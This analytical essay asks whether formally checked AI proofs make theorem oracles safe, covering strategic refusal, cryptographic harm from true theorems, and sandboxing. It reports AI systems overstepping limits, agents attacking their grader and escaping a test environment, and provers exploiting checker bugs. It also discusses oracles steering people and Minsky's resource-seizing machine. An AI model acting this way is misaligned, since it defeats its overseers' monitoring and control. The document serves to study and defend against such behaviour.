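In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) limit an oracle's answers without using proofs. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have written and believe to be safe. Because it needs no proof checker, it can answer questions about the world, such as which company's shares will do best next week. People wait a week, then reward the oracle according to how its choice ranked. With four companies on the list, the reward is 1 for naming the best, 2/3 for the second, 1/3 for the third and 0 for the worst.

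An oracle that predicts a rise in the stock market can make its prediction come true if investors hear it and buy. A theorem oracle can't do this, because a mathematical statement is true or false whatever anyone says about it.

Short answers can also add up to a long one. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second, and each could then supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that people must verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second. They also want each oracle to maximize only the reward for its next answer, so that it gains nothing by planning across several.

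### Strategic refusal

None of these designs can force an AI to answer. Fischer calls this a "potentially fatal obstacle", because an AI could steer people by withholding answers. If people have three plans for a new technology, each depending on a different theorem, the AI could choose to prove only the theorem behind the plan it prefers. That theorem would be true, but people would believe that the other two were too hard to prove.

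Christiano tried to solve this with incentives. In his 2010 scheme, each question goes to a new AI, which its operators release into a harmless world if it succeeds and destroy if it fails. If the AI cares about its own fate more than anything else, it will give a proof whenever it has one.

Other commenters argued that the AIs might cooperate even if they could never communicate. Each would know that the others reasoned the same way, so it could expect them to reach the same decision. An AI might therefore accept its own destruction as part of a policy that eventually sets one of them free. Christiano replied that no AI would do so if it put its own fate first, since the others could never repay it.

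A commenter then pointed to a thought experiment, *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. One machine wants paperclips, another wants staples, and the millionth digit of π decides which of them controls the universe. The winner can make 10¹⁰ of what it wants or 10²⁰ of what the other wants. Before knowing the digit, each machine would agree that the winner should make what the loser wants. The question is whether the winner should keep the agreement once it knows it has won. Similarly, an AI might commit itself to cooperating before it knows whether it will be one of those that must sacrifice.

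Christiano later added a note to the post saying "This scheme doesn't work at all." That goes further than the argument requires. Nobody has shown that separate AI systems would cooperate like this, and the scheme might work on an AI with the right priorities. But people would have to know the AI's priorities, and the oracle was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

Fischer suggests partial remedies, such as giving several AIs problems of varying difficulty and no longer using any that fail where they should succeed. This works when the difficulty is known, but it works badly on famous open problems, which are the ones people most want to solve. If an AI had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2020, nobody could have said whether it was unable or unwilling.

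People can also decide all their questions in advance, including what they will ask after each possible response. The AI then can't lead them to a question they hadn't thought of. But Fischer admits that they may not be able to come up with a good plan.

### Whether a safe oracle is useful

Bob grants that Alice's machine might be safe, then tells her that "it's now useless". Alice replies that it could tell them whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and advance mathematics by two hundred years. Bob doesn't dispute this. He speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works on the theory of AI safety, and says that people there almost never know exactly which theorem they want to prove. Most of their work, he says, is thinking up the theorems. He expects that Alice's machine would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead but advance theirs by "maybe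 a week or a month".

So Alice suggests that the machine could propose theorems too. Bob answers that this would give it a rich output channel again, and many ways to influence the design of future AI.

Bob's standard for a useful oracle is that it makes possible what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, something drastic enough to stop anyone from destroying the world with AI. In a 2021 conversation, the researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky about AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI that only proved theorems could save the world, building it would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. He thought a fairly shallow system might prove something like the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, by learning a vast number of patterns. But he doubted that proving theorems this way had much in common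 with helping people make AI safe.

Fischer is more hopeful and lists what people might do with an oracle that uses interactive proofs:

| Use | Is it possible? | Would it be a pivotal act? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, designing software and hardware to a specification, finding security flaws, breaking ciphers | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Designing molecular machines | Unclear | Clearly |
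| Finding better designs for AI systems | Probably | No |
| Finding AI systems that people can understand | Unclear | Maybe |

The last of these would replace neural networks with programs from some more readable class, and the oracle would search that class for the best-performing program. A commenter objected that a one-bit oracle could only confirm that a good design exists. Fischer answered that people can extract the whole design with yes-or-no questions, as in the puzzle with the weights.

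Every use on the list needs a formal specification, which Fischer names as the main obstacle. This obstacle is Bob's complaint in another form. People have exact specifications for much of the first row, where some results would be dangerous in themselves. Specifying molecular machines would require a reliable model of the physics, and specifying understandable AI would require a definition of "understand".

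Bob's argument is weaker where people already know what they want to prove. For example, con-leche's developers wanted a proof that their verified kernel never accepts a contradiction. Once the program and the statement existed, they could have learned most of what they needed from a single trustworthy bit. That is a gain in safety, though far short of a pivotal act.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their proofs in full, and none of the best-known proofs of 2026 came through a one-bit channel. Mathematicians could learn much more from the full proofs than from a single bit, but anyone who argues that a system releasing full proofs is safe because Lean checked its output cannot rely on premise 3.

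## Harm from true theorems

A proof checker cannot support premise 4, that a true theorem does no harm. Even if its verdict is a single trustworthy bit, that bit gives people a fact, which they may use to hurt someone. The checker's kernel receives only a statement and a proof, so if the theorem is about a cipher, the verdict is the same whether a billion people rely on that cipher or nobody does. This limit applies even when the statement is exactly the one people meant and nobody is misled.

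Sometimes the danger is in the method a proof contains. For example, one way to prove that 91 is not prime is to show that 7 × 13 = 91. Another uses Fermat's rule that dividing 2^(p−1) by an odd prime p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 can't be prime. Both proofs establish the same statement, but only the first gives the factors.

The 617-digit public number in someone's RSA key is the product of two secret primes. Everyone already knows that this number isn't prime, but a proof that gives its factors reveals the two primes, and anyone who has them can read the owner's encrypted messages. Another proof could show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and a proof checker's kernel would accept either one.

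Knowing that a theorem is true can also matter, even without a method for exploiting it. Once a popular cipher is known to have a weakness, attackers know there is something to find, and the cipher's users know they should replace it.

A theorem can also disprove an assumption that other people relied on. Many results in computer science have the form "if A is true, then this problem is hard". If someone proves that A is false, such a result is still true, and the problem may still be hard, but the result no longer gives people a reason to think so.

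### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula satisfies all of its clauses, which are short, such as "a or b or not c". With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was that the worst cases always take exponential time, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. More exactly, it was that for some constant c above 0, no algorithm can solve every formula in fewer than about 2^(cn) steps.

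OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation a day later. Its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), presents an algorithm by an internal Claude model, with a Lean formalisation. The algorithm also counts the solutions. The exponent o(n) grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so for any constant c > 0, the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough.

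"Eventually" can mean only for very large formulas. Suppose, for illustration, that the exponent is n divided by the square root of log₂ n. At 65,536 variables the exponent is n/4. It doesn't fall to n/100 until the formula has 2^10,000 variables.

Stefan Szeider of TU Wien analyzes OpenAI's algorithm in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the settings in OpenAI's paper. He finds that the version in the main text tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^(10^10) variables. A better version in an appendix does the same on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms, so OpenAI's algorithm is no improvement on the most naive program for any formula that fits in a computer.

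Szeider also read the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. The check therefore worked. But the claim "this algorithm runs in 2^o(n) time" would read the same, and Lean would still have accepted the proof, if the speed-up began at 50 variables. People can write the task of breaking a cipher as a formula, so a method that was fast at practical sizes could have been a disaster for the internet.

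The refutation of ETH has removed the support for every lower bound that depended on it or on a stronger version called SETH. For example, computer scientists had proved that if SETH holds, no program can count the edits that separate two texts of length n in much less than n² steps. A faster program might still not exist, but people now have more reason to look for one. Many of these consequences would be welcome. A faster program for comparing texts, for instance, would also compare genes faster.

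### What other people built on it

Other researchers soon applied the work to cryptography. Elliptic-curve systems start from a public point on a curve and a secret whole number k. The owner publishes k times the point, and an attacker tries to recover k. A Slovak news item by kjfriedo, *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, reports that a group in Bochum posted a faster method before October was over. For curves over b-bit primes, its expected running time is

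2^O(b / (log b)^(1/4))

The best general methods before it took about 2^(b/2) steps, or 2^128 for P-256, a curve used across much of the internet. The O stands for an unknown constant factor in the exponent. If that factor were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the new method would take about 2^152 steps on P-256, more than the old methods need. It would be faster only for primes longer than 65,536 bits. The group gave no actual step count for P-256, and nobody has publicly recovered a key this way.

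Using an algorithm for logic puzzles to break a cipher takes some ingenuity. An attacker has to write the cipher as a formula, which usually has far more variables than the key has bits. If a 256-bit key needs 256², or 65,536, variables, even an algorithm that takes 2^(n/100) steps on n variables needs about 2^655 steps, while trying every key takes only 2^256. So the attacker needs an encoding in which the number of variables grows roughly in proportion to the key length.

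On 21 November, 26 days after OpenAI's announcement, *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) gave such an encoding for a problem from lattice cryptography, a different family of ciphers. The note's listed author is ChatGPT "with a lot of prompting from Nigel Paul Smart". The attack uses a theorem from the new preprints about networks of yes-or-no variables, and doesn't follow from the falsity of ETH alone. Smart and ChatGPT describe the sizes at which it would start to help as astronomical and do not claim a practical attack.

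No one has shown that any of this work has broken a system in use. It does show that people can find consequences of a proof that are not apparent from its headline, and that they now do so within weeks.

### The lattice papers

Lattice cryptography hides a secret in a set of linear equations with a small error added to each. Anyone could solve the equations with school algebra if there were no errors, but the errors are believed to make the problem hard even for a quantum computer. The US government therefore chose two lattice systems, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, as standards. Both use structured lattices, in which the numbers follow a regular pattern that saves space. Unstructured lattices are less efficient but may give attackers less of a pattern to exploit.

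On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with machine-checked proofs. The main one contains a quantum algorithm for certain structured problems. These problems have two size parameters: n, the size of each structured block, and k, which determines the number of blocks. For a fixed k, the running time is

n^O(log n)

which grows much more slowly than an exponential. Again, the formula alone doesn't reveal whether anyone is in danger. At n = 256, the size in both standards, 256^(log₂ 256) is 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴. Ordinary computers can manage that many steps. But the O hides a factor that grows with k, and a factor of just 16 would turn 2⁶⁴ into 2^1,024.

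The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, was given the job of working out how much computation the attack would actually need. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards this way. The panel calls this scale "galactic". Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still much too slow to be practical.

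The attack gains its advantage as n grows. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add security by raising k, so the theorem mostly concerns a method of scaling that they don't use. CIRG still expects people to improve the attack soon, and leaves open whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems. It recommends that organisations keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and combine systems based on different mathematics.

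NIST (2026), the US standards agency, responded on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. It also told organisations to move to them faster, starting with their most critical systems. Otto (2026) notes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that NIST had already chosen a backup, HQC, that doesn't use lattices.

Anthropic had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. This gave the panel time to publish its assessment on the same day as the papers. But by the last weekend before publication, Otto reports, people online were speculating that an AI company had broken widely used encryption.

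The Lean proof established that the algorithm has the running time stated in the theorem. This was valuable because the reviewers had two weeks and didn't want to spend them looking for a sign error. They still had to find out how much computation the attack would take at the sizes in use, and they used AI models to help optimise the attack, since a real attacker would not stop at the version in the paper. They also had to judge how much more the attack might improve and whether the standards were still the best choice.

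Some of these questions have formal versions. For example, someone could prove in Lean that this algorithm needs more than 2^1,000 operations on ML-KEM. But users need to know that *no* feasible attack exists, which is a claim about every possible algorithm, and nobody knows how to prove it. Other questions, such as who should see the draft first, aren't mathematical.

### How true theorems help defenders

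Premise 4 is false for some theorems but true for most. Fermat's Last Theorem has no known harmful use, and the same is true of almost everything in Mathlib. The two cases above are among the more alarming theorems of the autumn, and neither has caused any known harm.

Results about ciphers also help the people who depend on those ciphers. The other three lattice papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, and CIRG counts them as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. A published attack can also help, because the mathematical weakness exists whether or not anyone has proved a theorem about it. Anthropic and OpenAI made this argument about a separate set of discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them.

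Replacing a broken system works better for some uses of cryptography than for others. If someone finds a way to forge signatures, software companies can switch to a new system and stop accepting the old signatures. Secret messages are harder to protect, because an attacker may already have copies, which a new cipher can't protect. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

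### Screening the questions

The people who run a theorem oracle can decide which theorems it may work on. If they fix the list in advance, the system can't steer them by choosing which theorems to offer. A board could refuse to ask whether a given procedure breaks a given cipher. For every other question, the board could work out what would follow from a yes or a no.

Suppose such a board had met in September 2026 to decide whether to ask if ETH is false. It could have listed the lower bounds that would lose their support, because each is stated with its assumption, and it would have known that a fast enough algorithm could break ciphers. But it could not have known that the speed-up would begin beyond 2^131,071 variables, or that the proof would lead to new work on elliptic curves, because both depend on a method that didn't exist yet.

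The board could have asked for only one bit and destroyed the proof. That would have kept the method from attackers, but everyone would have known that a faster algorithm exists without knowing whether it works on real problems, and they would have had to prepare as if it did.

Something like this happened in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses didn't affect the new standards and weren't an immediate threat to the public. They had reported them to the US government and will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). US agencies had mentioned the discoveries on 2 December and urged a faster move to the new standards, without naming a broken algorithm.

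Withholding the method didn't stop people from guessing about it. The NSA had told operators of the US government's most sensitive classified and military networks to remove certain algorithms. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptography library, inferred from the list that the method might target 256-bit elliptic curves. If he is right, attackers could also have learned where to look from the government's advice to defenders. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects this and other guesses and warns that frightened organisations may rush their upgrades and take important systems down.

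Whenever a board screens results, people can learn from what it withholds. If it publishes 99 answers and withholds the hundredth, readers will study the hundredth question. The board could delay every answer by the same fixed period, so that a delay reveals nothing, but it can't warn a cipher's users without revealing that something is wrong with the cipher.

### Screening the results

A reviewer who has the finished proof knows much more than one who has only the question. In the lattice release, for example, the experts could calculate the resources the attack would require, and the panel found no reason to keep the papers secret. But they could assess only that attack, not the improvements they expected.

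Machine checking can make it harder to foresee how a theorem might be used. Before proof assistants, mathematicians usually had to understand a long proof before they trusted it, and some would see its uses along the way. A kernel can accept a proof before anyone understands it. The page for *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". Reviewers who understand only parts of a method can hardly foresee everything it might do.

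Delaying a result for review can also give defenders time, but only until someone else has the result. OpenAI and Anthropic published their refutations of ETH a day apart, and they found the weaknesses in current cryptography separately. If one company had held back its refutation for a year, the public would still have had the other's within a day.

Governments can try to screen every laboratory at once. In early December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules for AI work on cryptography, which could require security clearances and give the government a "first look" at findings. Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. The rules might also limit what commercial users can get AI models to find out about weak ciphers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

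Technology companies and independent experts replied that such controls would damage national security, as Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*. One objection is that nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics, and American rules don't bind laboratories abroad. Soghoian adds that many cryptographers regard the NSA as a malicious actor, and that because the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret, outsiders can't tell whether the agency is protecting the public or its own ability to read messages. A screening body needs people who understand the result and share the interests of those it could hurt, and a proof checker can't supply either.

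Screening is most reliable for routine questions, such as whether a program meets its specification, because people know beforehand what they will do with either answer. It is much less reliable for famous open problems, because mathematicians want those solved largely for the new methods, and nobody can review those methods in advance.

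## What a checked proof shows about the system that wrote it

The first four premises are about a system's output and what people learn from it. Premise 5 is that the system has no other effect on the world, so it covers everything the system does while looking for a proof, none of which reaches the proof checker.

### Equal proofs get equal verdicts

Suppose people ask three AI systems to prove that a 309-digit number from an old RSA key is not prime. All three submit the same proof, which gives two large numbers and shows that their product is the number in the key. The first system found the factors with a new method. The second used a known method and ran it for months on a million computers it had broken into. The third copied the factors from the key owner's private files. Each time, the kernel multiplies the two numbers, gets the number in the key and accepts the proof.

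The general argument has four steps:

1. A checker receives a formal statement s and a proof p, and its verdict V(s, p) depends on nothing else.
2. Two systems that submit the same p for the same s therefore get the same verdict.
3. One of them may have kept to its operators' limits while the other ignored them.
4. The verdict is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it which system they are dealing with.

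Kang and Kim treat this as a strength, since people can rely on a proof without trusting its author. For the same reason, the check gives them no way to judge whether to trust the author with anything else.

Accepted proofs are evidence of a system's mathematical skill, particularly when it solves open problems and so can't have copied the answers, but they aren't evidence of its restraint. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The checkers would have given the same verdicts if Claude had misbehaved while looking for the proof.

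On hard problems, success can be slight evidence that a system broke its rules. Suppose 90 of 100 systems keep to their limits and the other 10 take extra computing power without permission. On an easy theorem all 100 succeed, so 10% of the accepted proofs come from rule-breakers. On a hard theorem, the extra power might raise the chance of success from 10% to 50%. The 90 systems then produce 9 proofs on average and the 10 produce 5, so about 36% of the accepted proofs come from rule-breakers. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the share rises whenever breaking the rules makes success more likely.

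A failed check can reveal more than a passed one about the system that wrote the proof. If comparator finds that a submission has redefined the plus sign, that is a good reason to suspect deception. A pass is a weaker reason to rule deception out, because a system that would cheat if it could will still submit a valid proof when it has one.

### Minsky's machine

An extreme example is a well-known thought experiment that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit to Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, in the 2003 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Minsky suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The program could do this without being hostile to people, because they would be using materials it needed for more computing power.

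The example's origin is uncertain. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that it "possibly originates" with Minsky. Yudkowsky had already published a version under that name in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), but that passage doesn't mention Minsky. In his version, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware. Minsky published a related warning in 1984, in an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, about programs designed to make themselves ever more powerful. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk up to 1993, lists the epilogue but not the Riemann example. Minsky may have given the example in a talk or a conversation.

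If such a machine found a proof, a working checker would accept it, even though the machine had destroyed everything else to get it.

Yudkowsky used the scenario to discuss two ways such a machine could come to exist. In the first, an AI pursues the proof only because somebody asked for it. Killing that person would defeat the purpose, and Yudkowsky thought an AI able to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice. He also expected researchers to see many smaller mistakes of the same kind first. In the second, the builders make the proof the machine's only goal. Yudkowsky considered this design recklessly stupid because it leaves out things people take for granted, such as that somebody has to be there to receive the answer and that nobody wants it badly enough to kill for it.

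He also pointed out that a goal which a machine can achieve once and for all gives it no reason to keep itself running afterwards. Proving a theorem is such a goal, since nobody can undo a proof. This might limit what the machine does once it has finished, but not what it does to find the proof.

In August 2026 Anthropic described a real attempt by Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, which failed but produced a new related result. Claude offered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. The Lean version of the result passed comparator. Claude's behaviour was close to what people would want from a careful colleague, but they know this from reading what Claude wrote, not from comparator, which would have accepted the same proof from Minsky's machine.

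### Specialised provers and general-purpose models

Two kinds of AI system write formal proofs today, and they differ greatly in what they can reach besides the checker.

A specialised prover searches for proofs inside a proof assistant such as Lean. It receives a goal, proposes a tactic, receives the remaining goals, and repeats until none are left. In the simplest design, it can interact only with the proof assistant. But a prover that can write new tactics can do whatever the computer running Lean allows, unless its operators permit only a fixed list of tactics or accept only finished proof terms. Calling a prover "specialised" doesn't guarantee either restriction. It also doesn't mean the prover has learned only mathematics, since developers often build provers by training a general language model further on Lean.

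A general-purpose model with tools can typically run programs, change files and start other agents, and it may have access to a network. When OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, they had a stored copy of the internet, so they could read web pages without sending anything to anyone. An agent with a live connection can both read pages and send information out.

In 2025, specialised systems such as Gauss, built by the company Math Inc., still produced some of the leading formal proofs. Gauss formalised the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are below a given number, with a tight bound on the error. In a Lean forum thread about the formalisation, *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (Poiroux, 2025), one reader replied, "Those are some monster proof bodies."

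By 2026 most of the famous results came from general-purpose models, though specialised provers remain useful. The organiser of Lean's AI formalization leaderboard prepared its problems using one such prover, Aristotle, and two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The leaderboard accepts any correct solution that passes comparator, so a sealed prover and an agent with full internet access could tie for first place, even though premise 5 is plausible only for the sealed prover.

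The difference has occurred in practice with an internal OpenAI model. In May 2026 the model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that this general-purpose model had also acted outside its permitted limits in other internal work. OpenAI paused access to it and later restored limited access with closer monitoring.

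The disproof was still correct, and checking it could not have revealed the other behaviour. OpenAI links both the model's usefulness and its unwanted actions to its persistence. A model that keeps trying for a long time is more likely to solve an open problem, but it also has more opportunities to do something its operators would not allow. One model's record can't show how common this is, but if persistence is the cause, the systems that are best at hard theorems may also need the closest supervision.

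### What training on acceptance rewards

Rewarding a prover for each accepted proof is a form of reinforcement learning. The training program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts. The simplest reward for a statement s and a proof p is

r = 1 if V(s, p) is "accept", and r = 0 otherwise

The proof check V doesn't depend on how the model behaved, so the reward r doesn't either. Two attempts that end in the same proof earn the same reward, even if the model spent one of them working on the goal and the other looking for a way around its restrictions. Training strengthens a habit of breaking a rule if doing so makes acceptance more likely, and has no particular tendency to remove the habit if it makes no difference.

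Developers can subtract a penalty from a model's reward for breaking rules, but they need a way to detect violations, which the proof checker can't provide. The model can also get more reward by breaking rules in ways the detector misses.

Training a model on whether a proof checker accepts its proofs has an advantage over training it on people's opinions. People may rate a confident but wrong argument highly, which teaches the model to sound convincing. If the checker is sound, it rejects invalid proofs however persuasive they are, so training should make the model better at writing valid ones.

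Rewarding a model only when the checker accepts its proof makes the proofs more reliable, but it doesn't make the model honest about its work. The model gets 0 whether it admits it couldn't find a proof or submits nonsense and announces success. Claude's advice to have a number theorist validate its findings was helpful, but a reward for acceptance alone would not have taught Claude to give that advice.

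There is little direct evidence about what this training produces, and most of it concerns cheating on the check. DeepSeek's prover exploited a fault in Lean's front end, and other models have found kernel bugs when people asked them to. Kang and Kim describe a case outside mathematics. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model were working on hacking tasks with their usual safeguards off. Most of them cheated, and they attacked the program that graded them before they attacked anything else. They later got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

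Those agents had instructions to hack, so the case can't show how often a prover would behave this way. It does show that an agent may attack its grader if that is the easiest way to pass, and Lean is the grader when a company uses it to score a model's proofs during training.

Kang and Kim also argue that the July agents and the model behind OpenAI's October proofs ran the same kind of loop, with attack programs as the candidates in July and proofs in October. A similarity in procedure doesn't prove that skill at one task carries over to the other.

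In a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. He also called the hypothesis the result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Breaking into a computer has a clear test, because the attack either works or fails. Few practical tasks have a test as exact as Lean's, so others may doubt that proof methods generalise so far, but a system's success in mathematics is still a reason to find out what else it can do.

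### A prover with no tools

The best reply to these worries is to build a narrower system that reads a formal statement and writes a proof term, with no tools, network access or memory of earlier questions. It couldn't take over other people's computers, however persistently it searched, unless it found a flaw in the program that contained it. It would come far closer to meeting premise 5 than a general-purpose agent. It would also be easier to train safely, because training can't reward a model for breaking out of its environment if it never breaks out.

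Kang and Kim's analysis of sandboxes explains why a small number of connections helps. A sandbox blocks forbidden actions but doesn't show that the program inside it is safe. It can block only actions that pass through it, so it works only if it covers every way out. If people can list all the ways out, they can check each one, but they also have to make sure the list matches the real machine. For a prover with one input and one output, the list may be short enough to check. For an agent that installs software and exchanges messages with other programs, it's hard to know when the list is complete. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the July attack, but the agents found a way out that the tests hadn't covered.

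A proof checker can help with premise 5 here if it checks a theorem about the container. Engineers could try to prove that the containing software passes on only the prover's answer, much as seL4's developers proved that their kernel keeps programs apart. The proof would rest on the same kinds of assumptions as the seL4 proof. Engineers would not have to prove anything about the neural network inside the container, which would be far harder. Kang and Kim recommend proving safety before deployment for any system that contains an agent.

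Sealing a prover removes many of the advantages that the systems behind the results of 2026 had. The Riemann proof grew out of months of conversation between Alpöge and Claude, and Alpöge credits Claude with some of the most surprising ideas. OpenAI's agents ran code and read other people's work. A sealed prover may eventually do as well without any of this, but none has yet. Mathematicians could use a general-purpose model to find the ideas and a sealed prover to write them in Lean, but then the general-purpose model is part of the system, and premise 5 has to hold for it too.

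### Evidence about the system itself

Anyone who relies on premise 5 needs evidence from outside the proof. The most useful evidence is a complete account of what the system could reach while it worked, including files, programs, networks, other agents and people. The account should describe the machine as it ran, because someone may have connected it to a network even if it was designed to have no connection. For a sealed prover, this account could make up most of the safety case.

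An agent with tools also needs a record of its actions, stored where the agent can't change it. After the problems with its own model, OpenAI began monitoring whole runs, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Its monitor can pause a run and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

People differ in how closely they follow the work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who contrasts the months an expert spent guiding Claude towards the Riemann proof with the single prompt that produced most of OpenAI's October results. An expert who takes part in the work is more likely to notice something odd than someone who receives a finished file. But Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and written versions of the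 proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody can read the full records of 10,000 agents either, so other programs have to do much of the reviewing, and people need to know how often those programs miss something.

Tests can add to this if they give the system something to gain by breaking a rule. OpenAI built such tests from failures it had seen, and found that a model that improved on them also behaved more safely in real use. It also replayed some of the earlier cases with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is encouraging, although the set of cases was small and a replay doesn't always lead the model to attempt the same thing. OpenAI's tests before staff first used the model had missed the behaviour altogether.

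The system's account of itself is weaker evidence than a checked proof. According to Mowshowitz, Claude put the chance that an effort like Alpöge's would succeed within 40 days at 0.05%, and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The proof already existed when Claude gave this estimate. Claude had no apparent reason to mislead anyone, but it was wrong about what a system like itself could do.

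None of this is proof, because the system's next action could be one that no test covered. Kang and Kim point out that a failed search has different consequences in mathematics and in security. A failed search for a proof wastes only computing time, but when a search for misbehaviour finds nothing, people go on to rely on the system and suffer later if the search missed something.

A system's good record in familiar conditions is much weaker evidence of how it will behave with new tools or on a much harder problem. Limiting what the system can reach makes the other evidence about it more useful, because the tests could have missed fewer situations.
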